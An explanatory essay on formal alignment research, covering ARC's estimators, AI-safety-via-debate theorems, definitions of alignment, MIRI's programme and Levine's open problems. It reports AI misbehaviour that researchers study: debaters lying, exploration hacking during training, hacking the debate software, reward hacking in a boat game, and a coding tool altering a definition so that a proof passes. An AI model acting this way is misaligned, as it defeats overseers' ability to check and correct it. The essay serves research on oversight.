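The work had taken about a person-year. Hilton and colleagues now consider it a strategic mistake, even given what they knew when they started, mainly because they should have foreseen that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. They have since moved their effort to conceptual work, writing, and infrastructure for using future, more capable systems. They regret working on the conjecture themselves, but that isn't an argument against stating it. OpenAI's model could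 refute it only because ARC had written down exactly what would count as a counterexample.

### From an estimate to an aligned model

Winer describes how such estimators might eventually produce an aligned model. Developers would monitor training and record each piece of structure as the model acquires it. They would turn these records into advice for a mechanistic estimator, which they could use to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure without ever seeing one. They would then train the model until that probability was acceptably small.

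The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has only part of what the plan requires. Its estimators work for random networks and a handful of other random problems, but the plan needs them to work for trained models of any design. Finding structure during training is harder still. By late 2025, ARC had made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained. ARC's *AlgZoo* covers models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that still count as "uninterpreted", while leading models may have trillions. The estimators also need a formula for the distribution of inputs, such as the normal distribution. Nobody has one for what people type into ChatGPT, so developers would have to work from a large collection of examples.

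Christiano describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation in principle, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

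Winer also lists "something to align to" as a missing ingredient, meaning a mathematically well-defined function, however slow and impractical, that scores how good a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world are. A better estimator can't supply this function, because it only estimates how often a detector will return 1, and people still have to build a detector that returns 1 in the right cases. Neyman and colleagues expect that a model smarter than its detector could find catastrophic outputs that the detector rates as safe, so the detector is only a proxy, however good the estimate.

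ARC hopes to deal with this through *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which checks whether an output looks good for the usual reasons. In the SmartVault, footage that looked good because of tampering would have an unusual explanation, and the system could raise an alarm without knowing what a diamond is. The method would need a definition of when two explanations differ enough to matter.

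## Human oversight as a question in complexity theory

People will struggle to build a reliable detector of catastrophic outputs if the outputs are too long or difficult for them to judge. If an AI system writes 50,000 lines of code overnight, nobody has time to read them all. Another AI system could help check the code, but it might lie. In complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, this becomes the formal question of which problems a limited judge can decide correctly with help from stronger systems that may not be honest.

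### Debate and PSPACE

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems, Alice and Bob, to argue in front of a human judge. Each gives an answer, then they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. In one example, the question is where the judge should go on vacation, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge knew neither fact beforehand but can follow each step.

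To prove results about debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The questions this judge can decide depend on how many statements it receives.

| Statements | How the judge reaches an answer | Problems it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| None | Works it out alone | P |
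| One | Checks a solution from Alice | NP |
| Two | Checks Alice's solution against Bob's objection | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | Follows a whole debate | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. Irving and colleagues prove that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play by both debaters leads to the right answer.

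They illustrate this by counting primes. There are 82,025 primes below 2²⁰. Suppose Alice claims there are 82,026. She must then say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half, and the judge checks that her two numbers add up to 82,026. The true counts, 43,390 and 38,635, add up to 82,025, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob picks a half she is wrong about, and she splits that half in the same way. After 20 such choices a single number remains, and Alice is wrong about whether it is prime. The debate could have ended at any of about a million numbers, but the judge has to test only one of them for primality. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false claim to pick, and she would have won.

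The judge's one test is good evidence only because Bob chose well. If Alice's error were in a single number and Bob picked halves at random, he would reach that number in about one debate in a million.

The judge doesn't have to read much of the debate either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that the judge can settle a question of length n by reading a number of transcript bits proportional to log n. This holds for every problem in PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class than PSPACE. For a question a million bits long, log n is about 20.

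Irving and colleagues describe these results as analogies and don't expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Debate works in practice only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they consider an empirical question. In their small test, the judge was an image classifier that saw 6 pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels. The dishonest debater had to commit to a false answer in advance.

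### Limits on the honest debater

The PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. If Alice and Bob were debating the number of primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the debate would still need only 1,000 choices, but Bob would have to know the exact counts for ranges of up to 10³⁰⁰ numbers to make them. A real system could not calculate these counts, so it could lose even if it were honest.

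Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require the honest debater to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They model human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that answers one question at a time. For tasks with exact mathematical definitions, a judge who questions one powerful but untrusted system can verify anything in PSPACE. This result, IP = PSPACE, fails once the computation can consult an oracle, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on competition between two systems. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since studied single-system protocols for computations that consult an oracle.

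Their theorem for consistent human judgment applies to any problem that a computer could solve in T steps by following explicit instructions and consulting the oracle. The honest debater needs about T log T steps, and the number of human judgments doesn't depend on T. The theorem requires *cross-examination*, in which separate copies of a debater answer questions without communicating. Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If a lawyer would need a million judgments to check a contract, Alice does roughly 20 million steps of work and the lawyer checks the one clause that Bob disputes. The result also holds when Alice must find the solution herself, provided she has found one and can write out an argument for it that people could check in full.

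People don't always give the same answer, and small differences in probability can add up. Suppose a plan must pass 1,000 checks, and human raters pass it on each with probability 0.999. Its chance of passing them all is 37%. If Alice claims that each probability is 0.9999, that chance would appear to be 90%, but a judge would need thousands of ratings of a single check to notice the exaggeration.

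For inconsistent judgments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the computation to be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than Kδ. The number of human judgments then grows with K², and the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the outcome more reliable.

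A constant number of judgments can still be large. With K = 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million samples of the disputed judgment. A more careful analysis could presumably reduce this, but the theorem describes how the number of judgments grows and does not give a practical figure.

The theorems also apply only when a person with enough time could check the complete argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether an honest debater can be efficient when no argument of reasonable length exists.

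### Flaws that neither side can find

Writing out a complete argument takes a lot of work. A programmer, for example, would have to document every part of a program in enough detail to answer any possible objection in advance. In *recursive debate*, as in the debate about primes, Alice instead breaks her claim into a few subclaims, Bob picks one to dispute, and she breaks that one down further.

Alice can choose subclaims that are much harder to judge than the original question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Beth Barnes. Let N be the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that N is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that N is prime, divides the numbers below N into ten intervals, and says that none of them contains a factor.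 Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one interval, but not which one. At most two of the ten contain a factor, so a guess succeeds at most 20% of the time, and he would have to keep guessing correctly for hundreds of rounds.

This is an *obfuscated argument*, meaning that both sides know it has a flaw but neither can find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments. If the judge requires Bob to point out the flaw, Alice will win, but a judge who lets Bob win without doing so will also reject sound arguments.

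### Betting on the subclaims

*Prover-estimator debate* changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks the claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to give a probability for each. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right about its direction, and loses if she is wrong.

Suppose Alice's claim requires ten subclaims to be true, one of them is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob can respond without finding the flaw, by saying that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero.

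In general, Bob is allowed to run Alice's strategy while he computes his probabilities. He can use it to look for errors she could exploit, and adjust the probabilities until, on average, she can no longer tell them from the truth.

The same tactic can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and she knows it. Bob can still reject her main claim by saying that exactly one subclaim is false. She can show only that he is wrong by 0.1 about a subclaim, although he is completely wrong about the conclusion. The protocol compensates by multiplying the rewards by a factor ρ in each successive round, and here ρ has to be 10.

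The theorem therefore uses a condition called *ρ-stability*. A breakdown into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of error, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. Reversing a quarter of the favourable studies would remove the majority, so the conclusion that most studies support the drug has ρ = 4.

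With d levels of subclaims, the theorem has two parts:

- *An honest Alice can win.* Suppose that, on all but a fraction γ of questions, a single available strategy answers the main question and every subquestion correctly, and that on all but a fraction γ the breakdown is ρ-stable. Then on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, some Alice has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob.
- *A dishonest Alice cannot do well on average.* For any Alice and any margin η, some Bob can hold her average payoff to P(her answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η. This part does not require stability or subquestions that anyone can answer.

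The protocol may reject a true claim that has no stable breakdown. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such a claim from an obfuscated false one.

They also prove a result about equilibria in which Alice commits to a strategy, Bob responds as well as he can, and neither can gain much by changing. If the conditions fail on at most ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, and the equilibrium is accurate enough, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. With ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and five levels (d = 5), she is right more than 95% of the time, but this guarantee requires that the conditions fail on at most about 2.4 questions in a million.

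Another limitation is the amount of computation Bob may need. If each claim has q subclaims, the bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), because he must consider every combination of true and false subclaims. The bound also grows with 1/η², and η has to shrink as ρ^(d+1) grows. For deep arguments, the bound is therefore lower than the computation needed to write out the whole argument only if ρ² is less than q. For ρ = 4, each claim needs at least 17 subclaims, and 2^(3q) is then more than 10¹⁵. This is an upper bound from a proof, so a trained Bob might need far less computation.

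An earlier preprint of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, repaired the theorem with a definition that uses each subclaim's overall probability, and then became co-authors.

### The cost of reaching agreement

Debate assumes that one of the systems may be lying. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asks how much communication is necessary even if everyone is rational and wants to cooperate. His model has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M tasks. Each task has up to D possible states and a function that gives every state a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is true and exchange messages until, for every task, their expectations of the value differ by at most ε, except with probability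 δ.

Nayebi proves that the number of messages they need is at most proportional to

M·N²·D + M³·N⁷ / (ε²δ²).

For one person, one machine and one task, the bound is D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, ignoring constants. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe the state, then D, the number of possible states, is about a billion. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the bound is also about a billion messages, nearly all of them from the D term. Scott Aaronson had shown that two agents who start with the same beliefs need only about 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are, which is 1,000 in this example. Most of the messages in the bound are therefore due to differences in starting beliefs.

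An upper bound can't show that a task is hard, since a better method might exist. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, and concludes from it that no method can avoid the overhead that comes with exponentially many tasks or agents. If the agents have limited computing power and their messages are noisy, his upper bounds become exponentially worse. He suggests looking for tasks with fewer relevant states, or for coordination methods that scale better.

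This is a clean formal statement, but agreement is only part of what people want from alignment. A person and a machine can agree that a bridge is safe and both be wrong. Nayebi also treats debate as a special case in which the two debaters must agree exactly. Debate doesn't quite match that description, because it can give the judge the right answer while the losing debater still disputes it.

### What the debate theorems leave out

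The debate theorems treat the oracle's answers as the truth. The version for inconsistent judgments can handle disagreement among raters, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share. Suppose an argument has a million steps and people would misjudge one step in a thousand. A dishonest Bob then has about 1,000 places where a false objection would succeed, and he needs only one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether debate can tolerate an oracle that is wrong on a limited or random set of questions.

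Irving and colleagues had already worried about what people can judge. In one example, two systems debate a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The systems narrow the dispute to a single inference about "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who knows basic logic might be able to check the inference without understanding those terms, but Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about relying on this. Debate alone also can't elicit latent knowledge that a system cannot explain to people.

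A theorem about optimal play also does not show that gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, will reach the equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, so the first to start lying again wins.

A model might also avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. Pfau's *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (2025), a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's research plan, treats preventing this as a separate problem from designing the debate. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025) likewise say that debate still needs guarantees about exploration, as well as a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human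 input. They argue that debate with all three would solve *outer alignment*, the problem of giving a system the right training objective.

The theorems are also about answers, whereas an AI agent can do harm through its actions. Irving and colleagues suggest holding one debate for each action during training. But an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day and gets 99.9% of them right still makes about one mistake a day. That may be tolerable if people can undo the mistakes, but a single irreversible one could outweigh everything else. Alice might also act outside the rules of the game. Irving and colleagues mention that she could hack the software that runs the debate so that both sides always win, and Bob would then have no reason to object.

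### Yudkowsky, Irving and Resolution

How much such theorems could achieve depends partly on who will use them. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a discussion between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky said that aligning superhuman AI is beyond current human institutions, or anything close to them, and Irving strongly disagreed. If Yudkowsky is right, even a correct theorem about debate might achieve little, because somebody competent would still have to check that its conditions hold for a real system and delay the system if they don't.

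Irving is the chief scientist and a co-founder of Resolution (originally called Sequent), which 80,000 Hours describes as a new organization working on the alignment of superintelligence. Its first areas of research include scalable oversight (supervising systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly), complexity theory, learning theory and agent foundations.

Resolution does not expect its theorems to add up to a complete proof of safety. It would consider a result useful if it showed that one family of training methods overcomes a particular obstacle and another fails, because companies would then know which to scale up and which to abandon. As a small example, the work on obfuscated arguments gives developers a reason not to rely on simple recursive debate, even though nobody has shown that a trained Alice and Bob would meet the conditions of the protocol that replaces it.

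## Whether alignment as a whole can be stated formally

Resolution plans to prove theorems about particular obstacles, and most other formal work on alignment also addresses one part of the problem at a time. A few researchers have tried to define the whole problem, but their definitions differ even in how they treat a small, everyday mistake.

Suppose a manager asks her AI assistant to move a noon meeting forward by two hours, meaning to 10 a.m. The assistant is trying to do what she wants, but it takes "forward" to mean later, as some people do, and moves the meeting to 2 p.m. Is the assistant aligned with her?

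### Three definitions and a misread request

Gordon Worley tried in 2018 to state the whole problem formally, and began with utility functions. Let X be a set of choices, U_H the human's utility function and U_A the AI's. The AI is aligned with the human over X if, for all x and y in X,

if U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y), then U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

By this definition the assistant is not aligned. The manager likes 10 a.m. best and 2 p.m. least, and the assistant ranks them the other way round.

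The formula doesn't express what Worley intended. He wanted the AI to prefer whatever the human prefers, and to be free to choose where she has no preference. But an AI that is indifferent between all choices gives them all the same utility, so it satisfies the formula whatever the human prefers. And if the manager doesn't care which room the meeting is in, the condition applies in both directions, so the AI must be indifferent about rooms too. Replacing both ≤ signs with < fixes both problems.

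The repaired version still allows an AI to take risks that the human would refuse. Suppose 10 a.m., noon and 2 p.m. are worth 10, 9 and 0 to the manager, and 10, 1 and 0 to the AI. Both rank the times in the same order, but given a choice between noon and a coin toss between the other two times, the manager prefers noon (9 against 5) and the AI prefers the coin toss (5 against 1). Adding gambles to X rules out this disagreement. But a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine includes in his survey, shows that two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their scale and starting point. The AI would therefore have to copy the human's utility function almost exactly, and would lose the freedom Worley wanted to give it.

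Worley then dropped utility functions, because people's preferences are too inconsistent to fit one. He also argued that a human and an AI never consider the same choices, only their own thoughts about them. His final version has two conditions:

- the AI's preferences follow its model of the human's preferences;
- the human's preferences follow her model of the AI's preferences.

The assistant meets both conditions because neither requires one party's model of the other to be accurate. It prefers 2 p.m. and thinks she does too. She prefers 10 a.m. and thinks the assistant agrees. The assistant is therefore aligned until she looks at her calendar and misaligned afterwards, although nothing about it has changed. Worley added the second condition because an AI with a very crude model of the human could meet the first one trivially. The final version also isn't formal, since it relies on undefined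 ideas such as one mind's model of another's thoughts, and it assumes that any system that deserves to be called AI is conscious.

Paul Christiano gave a deliberately informal definition in the same year, under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is *trying* to do what the operator wants. The assistant meets this definition because its mistake comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from its motives. Learning how the manager uses "forward" would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Christiano calls the definition extremely imprecise but expects it to match some more precise concept, which might become clear only after a good deal of progress.

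Both "trying" and "wants" need that precision. Developers can't tell what an AI is trying to do from the objective they trained it on. Evolution selected people for reproducing, but most people are not trying to have as many children as possible. Developers can't tell from the AI's behaviour alone either, because an assistant that understood the manager and wanted to annoy her would also choose 2 p.m.

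A theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Levine describes, answers half of this question. If we already know an agent's goal, we can infer its beliefs from its choices. Suppose we know that the assistant wants the meeting at the right time, which is worth 1, and that asking the manager carries a penalty. We raise the penalty until the assistant stops asking and guesses. If it switches at a penalty of 0.3, it must be 70% confident in its guess. The theorem extends this method to an agent that performs nearly as well as possible under many changes to its surroundings. We can recover an approximate model of cause and effect from such an agent's choices. The theorem doesn't establish whether the assistant wanted to help.

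Supporters of Christiano's definition say it isolates the most urgent part of the problem, because an AI that is trying to help seems much less likely to cause a catastrophe. Critics reply that it treats other urgent problems as matters of competence. For example, a well-meaning assistant might be bad at protecting people's values from manipulation by other AI systems.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. An alignment problem can arise if the AI's objective differs from the principal's, or if one of them has information that the other lacks. In the meeting example, the manager and the assistant want the same thing, but the assistant can't see what she meant and she can't see how it understood her. LaCroix also asks whose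 objectives count, since the assistant's mistake would benefit a colleague whose flight lands at 1 p.m.

| Definition | Is the assistant aligned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Worley's first version | No | It ranks the times in the wrong order |
| Worley's final version | Yes, until the manager notices | Each thinks the other shares their preference |
| Christiano's | Yes | It is trying to do what she wants |
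| LaCroix's | Not enough for her, but enough for the colleague | Each lacks information that the other has |

Nobody can prove or refute a conjecture about alignment as a whole without first choosing between definitions of alignment. For example, under Worley's first version, once repaired, it is true almost by definition that a competent, aligned assistant will put the meeting where the manager wants it, but under Christiano's definition this claim is false.

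LaCroix's definition is useful for diagnosing real systems, such as predictive policing. Software meant to reduce crime learns from arrest records, so it sends more officers to places where the police have already made many arrests. This leads to more arrests there, and the residents have the least power to correct it. But the definition is far from a formal statement. In nearly every delegation, one side knows something the other doesn't, so by this definition a problem *can* arise nearly everywhere, and no counterexample could refute that claim.

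LaCroix considers it a category mistake to talk of "solving" alignment, because alignment is a class of problems that occur in degrees. The essay *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* adds that alignment needs constant upkeep, like a marriage, and that nobody expects a paper called "The Solution to Geopolitical Stability". One reader replied that a system that reliably did this upkeep would be a solution. The reader has a point, since mathematicians can prove things about processes that never end. The regret bounds in Kosoy's agenda, for instance, cover a learner that responds to an adversary for any number of rounds. Disagreement about the target of alignment is a greater obstacle to a formal statement, because somebody has to specify the reward before anyone can calculate regret.

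### Incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that nobody could fully write down what the principal (the person the agent acts for) wants. They compare a reward function to a contract. A *complete contingent contract* would align the agent with the principal perfectly by specifying what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world, but economists and legal scholars concluded decades ago that people can rarely write one.

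Their example of an ordinary contract is an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. This seemingly complete contract has no terms for what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People leave such gaps because they can't think of everything, because careful drafting is expensive, or because no court could verify the facts. Sometimes they leave gaps on purpose, planning to renegotiate when they know more.

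Most of these reasons apply to reward functions too. OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the boat went round in circles hitting targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They also cite work by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen to argue that people's views of their own interests don't add up to a coherent measure of social welfare. Someone must judge which values to pursue, and the result will be misaligned with some people's values.

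This argument rests on long experience and is not an impossibility theorem, though the bound from Marklund and colleagues on how many bits a proxy must carry comes closer to that. It is also an argument against a complete list of what people want, which is different from a formal statement of the alignment problem. An assistance game is fully defined even though nobody writes down the human's goal. Economists went on to prove theorems about which incomplete contract is best. For example, if only the agent knows what a project will cost, and the agent is wealthy and doesn't mind risk, the principal can sell the project to the agent for a fixed sum. The agent then has every reason to run it well. The result shows that incompleteness can be studied precisely, though few people would want to hand a project over to an AI on those terms.

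Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are most interested in how law and custom fill the gaps. A court can read into the contract that the peas must be edible, and a human assistant may know how people in the office use "forward". Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can fill gaps in the same way, but this would again require defining what counts as filling them correctly.

### MIRI's mathematical programme

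In the early 2010s the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) told potential recruits that making AI safe was mostly a mathematical problem, not a programming one. Its staff admitted that most of the open questions were still philosophical, but they planned to turn these into mathematics and then solve them.

MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* gives causality as a precedent. Philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone could learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that data can sometimes reveal causes without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that finds them in seconds. But MIRI warns that people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out" than at turning mathematics into engineering. For subtle reasons, MIRI disagreed with some sophisticated thinkers who had said that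 Solomonoff's theory of prediction, on which AIXI is based, completely solved the problem of learning from experience.

Soares and Fallenstein use a historical example to argue for doing the theory first. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe examined the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and argued that no mere mechanism could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position. Poe was a careful observer, but he lacked the idea of searching a tree of possible moves. Soares and Fallenstein thought that researchers might similarly lack ideas they need to understand general intelligence.

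Their agenda lists fourteen "technical problems" and one "philosophical problem". Nearly all of the technical problems are "what" or "how" questions, often containing a word such as "satisfactory". Only one, about utility indifference, is purely a yes-or-no question.

According to MIRI (2024), the institute concentrated on this kind of theory from 2013 and moved to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. By the end of 2020, Soares thought the 2017 effort had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction, but it kept a smaller research programme.

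MIRI's retreat is weak evidence about whether alignment is a mathematical problem. The effort that Soares said had failed was the engineering-heavy one, and MIRI changed course mainly because it lacked time. A commenter on the announcement thought it was too early to change course even for that reason, since perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever developed an original approach. The commenter noted that physicists spent decades looking for the ether before special relativity arrived quite suddenly.

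### When the precise question is the wrong one

Other people who know this research well think that alignment is mainly a conceptual problem and that the missing work comes before the mathematics. They think a definition written too early can direct everyone's effort to the wrong question. Some add that the available problems are either ill-defined or, when they concern arbitrary programs, too hard for anyone to make progress on.

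Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, the copy is certain to make the same choice, so cooperating is better, but standard causal reasoning still recommends defecting. A theory that gets this case right has to specify what counts as a copy, including whether the same algorithm counts if it is written in another programming language, and whether a program counts if it makes the same choice 98% of the time.

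Levine describes one precise answer, a program called CliqueBot that reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if every character matches its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate with each other, and no opponent can exploit them. But a CliqueBot will defect against a copy of itself that differs only by an added blank line.

FairBot is a better answer. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, but Löb's theorem, which made the agent in the five-and-ten problem take the $5, here has a happier result:

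1. Let P be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If P has a proof, each FairBot eventually finds the proof it needs and cooperates, so P is true.
3. Standard arithmetic can prove step 2, because it can describe both programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can then prove P, so both FairBots cooperate.

Nobody could have deduced FairBot from CliqueBot without first deciding that an opponent's behaviour matters and the exact text of its code doesn't. This supports the view that concepts have to come before formalization. But CliqueBot and Worley's first formula are so precise that their flaws are obvious, whereas a vague account of "copies" could have hidden CliqueBot's flaw for years. Formalizing early does most harm when people build a theory around a definition without testing it on simple cases.

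### Levine's open problems

Levine's survey concentrates on three properties of AI systems and does not attempt to define alignment as a whole. Levine hopes mathematicians can learn to define and measure whether people can understand an AI's internal structure, whether they can steer its behaviour, and whether it cooperates with people and other AI systems. He leaves what AI ought to do, and who decides, to philosophy, ethics, economics and politics. He notes that many safety researchers find the three properties important but feel that something essential is missing.

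The survey's main sections end with a total of eight open problems, and an online repository called Math for AI Safety (MAIS) holds many more. AI systems wrote much of the material. One night in July 2026, while Levine was asleep, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 produced about 200 pages of problems. He then had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol check whether they were open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety.

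MAIS-01 is about FairBot. A real program can't search for proofs forever, so the logician and AI researcher Andrew Critch studied a version that considers only proofs of up to k symbols. Two copies cooperate if k is large enough, but nobody knows how large that is. The problem is to choose a proof system and answer this question:

Suppose the system has a proof of at most k symbols that "if P is provable, then P is true". How many symbols can the shortest proof of P itself require?

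If the answer were k², a 1,000-symbol proof of the premise would guarantee a proof of P with at most a million symbols, which a computer could handle. If it were 2ᵏ, the limit would be about 10³⁰¹ symbols, too many for the guarantee to be useful in practice. This is a proper mathematical question, but its value for safety is less clear. Levine warns that programs that can read each other's code might also cooperate against the people they work for.

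MAIS-08 is closer to the usual worry about proxies. In an earlier experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right and ignored it. Levine reduces the game to one dimension and trains a small two-layer network to imitate perfect play, with the coin in a random position in a fraction ε of the training games. The problem is to find the probability, over the network's random starting weights, that it moves right when the coin is to the left. The answer should be a function of ε, the network's width and how its input is encoded. For linear policies, there is already a theorem that the result depends on the input encoding and not on the starting weights. For ordinary networks, the question is open even with two neurons and ε = 0.

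MAIS-06, a yes-or-no problem in the collection, concerns small networks that add numbers on a clock face with p hours. Researchers have found that trained networks often do this with waves of particular frequencies, which people can read from the weights. The problem is to decide whether the "simplest" perfect solutions near such a network all use this method. "Simplest" has an exact definition, based on how many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well. The first interesting case has p = 5 and nine neurons, and a single exception would refute the claim. By contrast, in MAIS-07, which is about how networks learn in stages, finding the right definition is part of the problem.

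Nobody appears to have announced a solution to any of the eight problems by early December 2026. During the checking before the list was published, Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof of the theorem behind MAIS-01 and suggested a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions in July, and others have since proved a version of it in Lean.

### Giving the problem to a machine

Eight unsolved problems would once have kept mathematicians busy for years, but in 2026 OpenAI's model Astra solved ten major open problems in mathematics, and an internal OpenAI model refuted one of ARC's conjectures. Zvi comments in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the barrier to a result is often just asking the right question. After the announcement, people found that two publicly available models could also prove one of the ten results, the existence of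 nonsofic groups (infinite groups that finite permutations cannot approximate), but nobody had used them to do so before.

A formal statement about alignment is more useful now than when MIRI began, because machines may be able to do work that once required a mathematician willing to spend years on it. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein already expected machines to take over much of the research, and they warned against delegating a crucial task before understanding exactly what it is. They argued that asking a machine for better approximations to Bayesian reasoning is fairly safe because people know what Bayesian reasoning is. Asking for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims" before anyone had developed probability theory would have been much riskier.

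In Manifund's *formalizing mathematical ai safety research in lean*, a mathematician asks for between $7,000 and $30,000 to work on this part of the problem. The applicant would write definitions and conjectures from alignment research in Lean by hand and let AI systems do most of the proofs. The applicant chose this division because they have seen an AI coding tool change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. Software can catch such a change by comparing the finished proof with the original statement, but no comparable tool can check whether the original statement was the right one.

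The application acknowledges that alignment theory is held back more by a shortage of good definitions and conjectures than by a shortage of proofs, and that nobody has a good mathematical definition of "safe". AI can help write statements as well as prove them, as it did for Levine, but people still have to judge which statements matter. Even in ordinary mathematics, Epoch AI relied on mathematicians' opinions to sort its open problems by significance, according to its *About FrontierMath* (2026).

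The applicant also plans to give each definition "sanity checks", which are short facts that should follow if the definition is right. For Worley's first formula, a suitable check would be that an AI indifferent between everything is not aligned. Without that check, a machine asked for a provably aligned AI could return one that doesn't care what happens to anybody, with a valid proof that it satisfies the formula.
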